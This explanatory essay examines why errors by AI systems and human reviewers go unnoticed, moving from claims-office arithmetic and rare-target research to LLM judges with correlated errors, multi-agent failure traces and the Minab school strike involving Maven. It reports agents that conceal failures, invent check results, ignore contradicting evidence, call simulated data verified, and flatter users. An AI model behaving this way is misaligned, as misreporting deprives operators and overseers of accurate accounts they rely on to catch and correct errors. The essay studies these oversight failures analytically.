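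AI agents add a further difficulty because the operator often sees only the agent's report of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can produce reports that conceal failures and can misrepresent the output of the tools they use. If an agent has to compare 40 invoices with bank records and cannot open three of them, it may still report that all 40 match. This report looks like one from a completed task, with no sign of the three missing checks. The operator could discover them by reading the agent's log or repeating some of the work, but people delegate tasks to agents largely to avoid doing this.

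### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written rules against several of these behaviours. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also not flatter users or try to make them rely on it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who wants to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

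In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when the stakes are high. It ranks a confident correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong one. Kalai and colleagues also want tests to rank no answer above a wrong one. But the ranking does not specify how confident a model should be before it answers, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The Model Spec's guidance on dependence mainly covers emotional reliance and isolation, which matter less to a caseworker than to someone who treats a chatbot as a companion.

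The evidence that models follow these rules is mixed. Invented references have nearly disappeared, but web search may have contributed as much to this as any greater readiness to admit ignorance. The rules against sycophancy seem to have worked less well. The Model Spec already warned against it in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and the later analysis found newer models even more approving.

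Compliance with the rules on dependence is harder to test because users may not recognise the harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude. It found patterns in which users' beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably.

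## Why review misses rare errors

A reviewer who spends two minutes on a claim gets some impression of whether the recommendation is right, even if it is fluently worded. The repair estimate may look a little high, or the photographs may not quite fit the description. But real claims are often odd, so many correct recommendations look suspicious too. The reviewer has to distinguish wrong recommendations (the signal) from correct ones that look wrong (the noise).

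Signal detection theory describes a reviewer's task with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The criterion is how suspicious a recommendation has to look before the reviewer objects. More time or better evidence can raise sensitivity, but changing the criterion only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Reviewers who object more readily catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations.

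### Thirty objections a day

Suppose the 10 reviewers in the claims office skim all 2,000 claims instead of checking a tenth of them properly. They catch 25% of the 40 wrong recommendations and wrongly object to 1% of the 1,960 correct ones:

errors caught = 0.25 × 40 = 10

errors missed = 40 − 10 = 30

false objections = 0.01 × 1,960 ≈ 20

Because errors are rare, two-thirds of the reviewers' 30 overrides are mistaken, even though they accept 99% of the correct recommendations. If half of the 2,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would catch 250 errors and wrongly override 10 correct recommendations, so 96% of their overrides would be right.

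Trying harder to catch errors would not solve the problem. Under the usual assumption that the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, reviewers who wanted to catch 30 of the 40 errors would have to object to about 16% of the correct recommendations, or roughly 320 a day. If a missed error and a false objection did equal harm, reviewers would minimize the total harm by objecting so rarely that they caught only two or three errors a day and made one or two false objections.

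A manager who looks into the 30 overrides will find that 20 were mistaken, but will find no record of the 30 missed errors. The manager's natural response is to tell reviewers to override only when they are sure. If the reviewers then object to 0.2% of the correct recommendations, they will raise about 4 false objections and catch about 4 errors. The share of overrides that are right rises from a third to a half, but missed errors rise from 30 to 36.

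The manager might still be right, because hurried overrides that take effect unchecked can add more errors than they remove, as in the earlier example. But if a colleague re-examines each override before it takes effect, a false objection wastes only 20 minutes, and the stricter policy saves some staff time but lets six more errors through. The manager can't tell from the override record alone how much harm those six errors do.

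### Searching for what is seldom there

This calculation assumes that reviewers or their manager choose the reviewers' criterion. In experiments, when the thing people are looking for becomes rare, they shift their criterion without being told to. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like an airport officer looking at X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did.

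One explanation is that people get used to pressing the "nothing here" key and press it before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested this with 20 young adults, half of whom could correct their previous answer. When targets appeared in 2% of displays instead of half, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% among people who couldn't correct themselves, but only from 4% to 10% among those who could, an increase that chance could explain. Allowing corrections seems to help mainly in easy, rapid searches. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used realistic images of luggage, rare weapons remained harder to find even though people could correct themselves.

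Most of the evidence suggests that people miss rare targets because their criterion for reporting one changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals showed no clear difference from novices. The average change in criterion may be an overestimate, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

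Testing this in real screening is hard because researchers can't control how common cancer is among patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the women had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

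The two settings differed in more than rarity, since in the laboratory the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed less there. This is reasonable, though people may also concentrate harder when they know researchers will score their answers. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues had found that rarity did not affect radiologists' accuracy. But it measured sensitivity, and when the team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted as a change of criterion would predict.

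A particular kind of error can be far rarer than errors in general. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The claims office's 40 daily errors might include 15 misread exclusions and one case where the system confused two customers with the same surname. Reviewers may get quite good at spotting misread exclusions and still miss mix-ups between customers almost every time.

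Reading a claim is different from scanning a picture, so these percentages do not carry over directly, although the office's 2% error rate is within the range that most of the experiments used. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" taught them how rare targets were. Claims reviewers get almost no such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline cases as targets when real ones became scarce. Reviewers who believe that the system is 98% accurate may expect few errors even without feedback, though I know of no experiment that tests this in an office.

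Attention may matter as well as the criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. If they are right, a second reviewer should help a lot, because two people's thoughts seldom wander at the same moment.

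### Errors the office never hears about

Reviewers could adjust their criterion sensibly if they knew how many errors they were missing, but the office learns about its errors mainly from complaints, and people complain about only some of them. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations are refusals, 20 are payments, and reviewers catch none of them. People who are wrongly paid are unlikely to complain. If a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appeal successfully, the office hears of 5 errors in 2,000 recommendations. It may then believe that its error rate is 0.25% when it is 2%.

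Lenders do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a default rate of 5%. If 200 of the 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the bank made 235 mistakes but can observe only the 35 defaults. Tightening its rules would probably lower the default rate and make the system look even better, even if most of the newly refused applicants would have repaid. Retraining the model on repayment records would not correct this, because those records include only people the old model accepted. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

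Decisions can also produce the outcomes that seem to confirm them. A fraud model might rate one district as risky, so that investigators examine 80% of its claims and only 10% of another's. If each district submits 1,000 claims and 5% are fraudulent in both, investigators will find 40 frauds in the first and 5 in the second, and the model will appear to have been right about the first. In lending, a poor score can raise a borrower's interest rate, and the higher payments can push the borrower into default. Conversely, a correct medical warning can look like a false alarm if it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness.

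Reviewers are also unlikely to notice when errors cluster in one group, as in the earlier example where 30 of the 40 errors fell among 100 unusual claims. Each reviewer would see about 10 of these claims a day among 190 ordinary ones, and would catch perhaps one of the three errors in those 10. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks. Only systemic oversight can reveal the pattern, and only if the records show which claims were unusual and which decisions were wrong.

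People may learn slowly even when they get feedback. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose in each of ten rounds whether to delegate a decision to an AI system from a pool of ten that varied in quality. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they improved only slightly over the rounds. Staff who use the same system every day should learn faster, because the experiment imitated a large market, where experience with one system reveals little about the next.

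### A sepsis alarm tested from outside

Hospitals can find out fairly reliably who had a disease, but they still have to compare that with the system's output. Epic, a major American supplier of medical records software, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

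A study compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of them. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it flagged 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

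A nurse on the ward would have had trouble noticing this. Staff often recognise sepsis themselves, and when they treat a patient the model did not flag, nothing records that the model missed the case. False alarms are easier to see, but staff expect them from a cautious warning system.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so these figures are weak evidence about newer versions. Later research on the original model suggests why earlier evaluations may have been too favourable. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The equivalent figure was 62% for predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing, when the study excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to test or treat the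 patient for sepsis. The model had apparently drawn much of its information from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

A poor predictor can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients but not others. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. A hospital needs to know both how often the alarm is right, which the Michigan studies measured, and whether patients do better with it, which the trial tested.

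### A second pair of eyes

An obvious answer to missed errors is to have someone else check again. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each check misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *r* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The second check then lowers the miss rate from 20% to 12% instead of to 4%, which is half of the expected benefit.

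A reviewer who skims and misses 75% of errors catches 10 of the 40. Two such reviewers would catch 17 or 18 if their misses were independent, and about 14 if the correlation between their misses were 0.5. The second reviewer catches a few more errors but doubles the labour and perhaps nearly doubles the number of false objections.

Two reviewers who see the same file are likely to miss the same errors. Neither can read a document that is missing from the file, and both see the same persuasive summary at the top. If they work side by side, each may also leave the difficult part to the other. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which several measures, including pairing searchers, failed to improve the detection of rare targets.

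Researchers can estimate how far misses depend on the target itself by showing the same person a picture twice. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites research in which people looking for a letter T among Ls missed it largely at random, so missing it once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, where some displays contained two different kinds of target, people missed the same target on both viewings more often than expected by chance (12.8% of cases compared with 6.8%), because some targets are harder to see than others.

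The mammography results are more encouraging. Radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the inserted cancers. Evans and colleagues report that all six laboratory readers found seven of these, and that at least one reader found each of the other eight. A second reading can therefore find many missed cancers, at least when the second reader works in different conditions from the first. A second claims reviewer with the same two minutes and the same summary as the first does not have that advantage.

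### When AI checks AI

Since people are slow and expensive, many developers use language models, called judges, to check other language models. A judge isn't subject to boredom, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

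Models give some of the same wrong answers because question writers try to make those answers tempting. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for some models having the same developer. Using a model from a different company is therefore only a partial safeguard. Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, marking the other models against its answers. The judges overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own. They underrated stronger models because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers as wrong.

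The same overlap affects people who seek a second opinion from another organisation. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Random ranking is a strange standard, since some applicants may really be unsuitable, but an unsuitable applicant and one whom all the models misjudge would receive the same 20 rejections.

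Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges adds. Each judge had to pick the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with reference answers. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two sets of instructions each. Their average correlation was 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

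The three strong judges were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Three independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. On a second set of questions, about response safety, the same judges averaged 71% and their majority vote only 68%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also reports that the best single judge beat the panel, because weaker models that shared errors outvoted it.

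Adding a different kind of checker may do little to catch the errors that others miss. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and small models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07), but adding the five small models to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only slightly, from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% of the three strong judges, so variety did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically to make such judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of one such system's confident errors.

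Part of this overlap may come from errors in the answer keys. When three strong models all reject the reference answer, the reference is sometimes wrong, and the researchers then count a shared correct judgement as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues altered up to 10% of the reference answers at random, and the correlation in the ten-judge panel barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the questions, while the strong judges were wrong on only about 32 of 400. A dozen faulty references would therefore make up over a third of each strong judge's apparent errors, so the true correlation among the strongest models could be noticeably lower than 0.56.

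People's errors may overlap less with those of AI. Xu and colleagues found that people and the language model they tested tended to fail on different types of tasks, which is a good reason to keep human reviewers. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so it was hard to know when to ask them.

Despite the overlap, AI review could help the claims office. Suppose a second model decides all 2,000 claims independently, also gets 2% wrong, and has errors that correlate at 0.56 with the first model's. The two models would share about 23 errors and disagree on about 34 claims, and the first model would be wrong on 17 of those 34. Checking the 34 claims properly would take the human reviewers about 11 of their combined 70 hours, and they would catch 17 errors instead of the 4 they find by checking claims at random. The other 23 errors would be among the roughly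 1,966 claims on which both models agree, and reviewers would have even less reason to open those claims than before.

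## How one error travels through linked systems

A wrong recommendation in the claims office can spread when other organisations rely on the office's decisions. Suppose the office sends every refusal for suspected fraud to a shared register, which other insurers consult and a bank uses to score loan applicants. A claimant whom the software confused with someone of the same surname now pays more for car insurance and cannot get a mortgage. The bank clerk sees a low score and does not know that a mix-up over a name caused it.

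### Complex interactions and tight coupling

The best-known account of failures in linked systems is the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which looks at two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if there is little slack between the parts, so steps follow quickly in a fixed order and nothing absorbs a mistake.

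Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each failure was fairly ordinary. Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have such accidents however careful their staff are, because nobody can foresee every combination of small failures and there is no time to understand one as it happens. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add more parts that can interact.

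A system that is either complex or tightly coupled is less dangerous than one that is both. Perrow described universities as complex but loosely coupled, and a mix-up between two departments can usually wait a week to be fixed.

Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, which they credited to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior staff can stop an operation. Complexity and coupling are also hard to measure, so Perrow's theory is more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting it. Tight coupling is often a design choice. The fraud register, for example, could delay each new entry for two weeks to give the claimant time to object.

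### Ninety-nine per cent right, fifty times over

If each step in a chain is right with probability *p*, the steps fail independently and nobody repairs an error, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

*p*ⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability *p* = 0.99, independently of the others, the whole process succeeds about 90% of the time with 10 steps, 61% with 50 and 37% with 100. A long process can therefore fail more often than it succeeds, even when each step seems almost perfect.

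The formula overstates the risk when later steps repair earlier errors. If an agent fully corrects 80% of its mistakes, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and 50 steps succeed about 90% of the time instead of 61%. Some errors also do no harm. An agent that misspells a search term may get no results and try again.

Errors that cluster in difficult tasks have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with an error in 0.1% of steps, and 10% are hard, with an error in 9.1% of steps. Overall, 99% of steps are still correct, but about 86% of 50-step tasks now finish without an error, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks.

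The formula can also understate the risk, because it counts only errors made in the steps themselves. If the first step starts from a false record, 50 perfect steps will still lead to a wrong result.

### Where agents' errors begin

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. For each run, the paper records where the earliest damaging error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it and which safeguards might have caught it.

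The errors usually occurred early. In the main collection of 88 runs, the median error came 18% of the way through, and typically another two-thirds of the run passed before it appeared in the final output. In 42% of the 95 runs, the error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped information. In some runs, the team started with the wrong task because a managing agent had garbled the question.

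In 74 runs, agents stored the error and used it again. Typically, one agent wrote a false claim into its plan or notes and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. The second agent had no particular sign that the claim was false, because it looked like any other item in the notes.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances between gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

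Noticing a problem did not help much either. Agents or tools flagged one in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers studied only failed runs. If the agents had fixed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The researchers also found real errors that agents had repaired before a different one caused the failure. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often the *p*ⁿ formula overstates the risk.

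Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the errors, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67%, checking beliefs against the outside world 43%, and human review 33%. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault was often in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

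These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. A language model, Claude, did all the classification, and the researchers did not have people repeat it. In 59% of runs in the main collection, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the point that human labellers had called decisive. This reasonably supports the finding that errors start early, but the exact percentages for each safeguard are much less certain.

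### The strike on the school in Minab

A false record can travel in the same way through a process that involves many people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of the Iranian military.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US missile that Iran does not have. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

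The number of deaths is less certain. Iranian state media reported at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. The prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

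Accounts of how the school became a target come mostly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In October 2026, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Bloomberg's sources said investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike.

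### From an old record to an approved target

The error was years old by the time of the strike. The school stands on land that an IRGC naval unit once occupied, and the main US targeting database still classified the site as an IRGC facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises Bloomberg's reconstruction, reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games.

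At least one US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

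In Perrow's terms, the database was closely linked to the strikes but not to the evidence against its own entries. A wrong classification could reach a commander automatically, but a correction required someone to find the analyst's note and copy it across. The officers who approved the Minab target apparently never saw the note, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' study mostly had the contradicting evidence and did not use it.

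The classification then entered the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources for planning military operations. Maven displays intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and helps staff match them with weapons. Officials told Bloomberg that work that used to take hours takes minutes with Maven.

AI's role within Maven is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says language models had a more limited role, scanning and summarising documents. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. No public source shows what Maven displayed for the Minab site or whether a language model processed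 the file.

The staff also had only days to assess and approve targets. The order for a large air campaign came in the last days of February, and US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. If the staff had three days, a single team working around the clock would have had just over four minutes per target. Several teams presumably shared the work, so the actual time may have been longer, but nobody has published it.

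### What each checker could have seen

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the proposed target, and according to The New Indian Express their confidence in the classification remained high throughout. Because they all worked from the same record, they were likely to miss the same errors, so their agreement that the building was an IRGC facility added little evidence that it was one.

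Imagery specialists had the best chance of noticing the error, if they had recent pictures. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because the imagery would date from about 2019, after commercial images had shown the walls and the pitch. The military's pictures may have been older or less detailed than reported, or they may have shown the changes without anyone recognising a school.

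Lawyers and commanders were further from the evidence. A lawyer who asks whether an enemy naval facility is a lawful target will usually conclude that it is. To find the error, the lawyer would have had to question the description, for example by asking when someone last confirmed it.

Anyone with an internet connection could have done so. Reuters reported that the school had a website and had been online for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*), and Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that it had its own entrance from the street. At one minute each, looking up 1,000 sites on a public map would take about 17 hours of work, which several people could finish in a morning. Time pressure alone is therefore a poor excuse for missing the school. But officers working on a classified network may not have been able to search the public internet from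 their desks, and the Minab school was probably easier to find online than many other sites.

Two other checks might have helped. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this review on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The other is review by the military's civilian-harm teams, which, according to NPR, check that targets are really military and help compile no-strike lists that cover schools. The Pentagon had cut the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, from 10 people to one, although ProPublica reports that it refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Officials said that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site and that the rules did not require it.

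Officials told Bloomberg that they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had failed. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that did not exist. This is more dangerous than knowing there is no check, because people who know a record is unchecked have some reason to check it themselves.

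### Old data or fast targeting

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that people caused the disaster and AI might have prevented it. The school was part of a deliberate target, which analysts would have chosen long in advance from a list built over decades. The mistake therefore probably existed before Maven processed it. Analysts had years to find the school and either missed it or failed to correct the database. Software doesn't tire, and it could have found the changes by comparing old and new satellite images or searching business listings.

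History supports part of this argument, since a bad record has led a military to bomb the wrong building without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of faulty intelligence and killed three people. TRT World quotes George Tenet, then CIA director, telling Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

It is less certain that AI would have caught the error. The strike went ahead even though an AI-enabled system with access to more than 150 sources was already in use. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and spotting a vehicle in drone footage is a different task from noticing a new wall. Still, the argument that AI would have caught the error applies only to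 software that somebody has set up to look for contradictions and connected to the relevant evidence. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

Bloomberg's reconstruction and the Pentagon's critics accept that the record was wrong but put more weight on speed. Every large military has wrong records, and target reviews are meant to find them before anyone fires. Maven allowed a limited staff to prepare more than 1,000 targets in days, which left less time to check each one. Some of that staff also believed that the software was checking for outdated information, and the Pentagon had cut the team most likely to ask about a school. On this account, AI did not create the error but helped it lead to a strike before anyone had properly checked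 the target.

Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when the attacker plans the targets in advance and chooses when to begin. The building in Minab would still have been there a week later, whereas a commander might have 90 seconds to respond to a drone. Commanders could therefore have waited for a fresh picture of the building, although they might have lost the element of surprise.

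Slower reviews had also failed, which weakens this account. Staff had looked at the building several times in the years before the war without correcting its classification, so a few more hours in February might have made no difference. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", a description that would also fit a strike planned entirely on paper.

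The two accounts are largely compatible. If the school had been classified correctly, it probably would not have been on the list, and AI had no known part in creating or preserving the error. The speed of the campaign probably made the error harder to catch, but nobody outside the investigation can say by how much. Evidence is missing on how long each reviewer spent on the Minab file, which images they opened, whether anyone vetted the intelligence, and what Maven showed them.

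### Maven in Somalia and Syria

A single strike can't show whether AI-assisted targeting kills more or fewer civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) looks for a pattern in the early use of Maven's image-recognition software, which US forces introduced in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis, published jointly with The Intercept in November 2026, concludes that civilian harm increased after the software arrived and that there is no evidence it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

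The first conclusion does not establish cause. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the analysis can compare periods but not strikes with and without the software. Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. If 20 strikes a year kill 10 civilians and 40 strikes kill 20, deaths have doubled even though each strike is no more dangerous than before. Human rights groups also began to investigate strikes in Somalia more closely, which may have raised the recorded death toll. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts of the time, so evidence from there may be a poor guide to how the software performed elsewhere.

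The second conclusion is more convincing. Supporters of AI targeting often claim that it protects civilians, so they should be able to show that it reduces civilian deaths per strike for similar targets. The secrecy prevents outsiders from testing this claim as much as it prevents them from blaming Maven. According to Airwars, the first public statement that Maven had helped identify targets in particular strikes came in early 2024, more than six years after the software reached Somalia.

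Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which Maven's part is better known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying him and two friends home from work at an olive press. His friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his account.

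The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not show whether the people inside were a threat. The commander may have had other reasons for the attack, but the case illustrates how a correct output from one step can lead to a false belief at the next. Testing the detector's accuracy would not reveal this kind of error, because the detector would pass.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

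The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, appears to address this problem. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

On a common reading, the directive does not cover decision-support software such as Maven, which proposes a target for a person to approve before a separate weapon flies to it. This is debatable, because the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including those that point out or rank potential targets for an operator. But these are functions of a weapon system, and Maven is planning software that does not fire weapons. Its users are still bound by the law of war, which requires attackers to do everything feasible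 to verify a target, whatever software they use.

Extending the directive to decision support would formally close the gap, and it might lead to more testing of systems like Maven before anyone uses them in a war. The requirement for human judgement probably would not have protected the school. By all accounts, several people judged the target and approved it because it was recorded as a naval facility.

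## Why known errors stay uncorrected

A US analyst noticed years before the strike that the Minab site had changed, but nobody corrected the targeting database. After someone notices an error, other people still have to believe the report, and somebody has to trace the cause, find and reverse the decisions the error affected, and change the system so that the error does not recur.

An organisation can partly correct a known error and still leave most of the harm in place. Suppose a claims office refuses a woman's claim because its customer search confused her with someone of the same surname, and she phones to complain. If a clerk corrects her file and closes the complaint, she gets her money, but the search will go on mixing up other customers. The people it has already affected get nothing if a programmer repairs the search but nobody reviews past claims.

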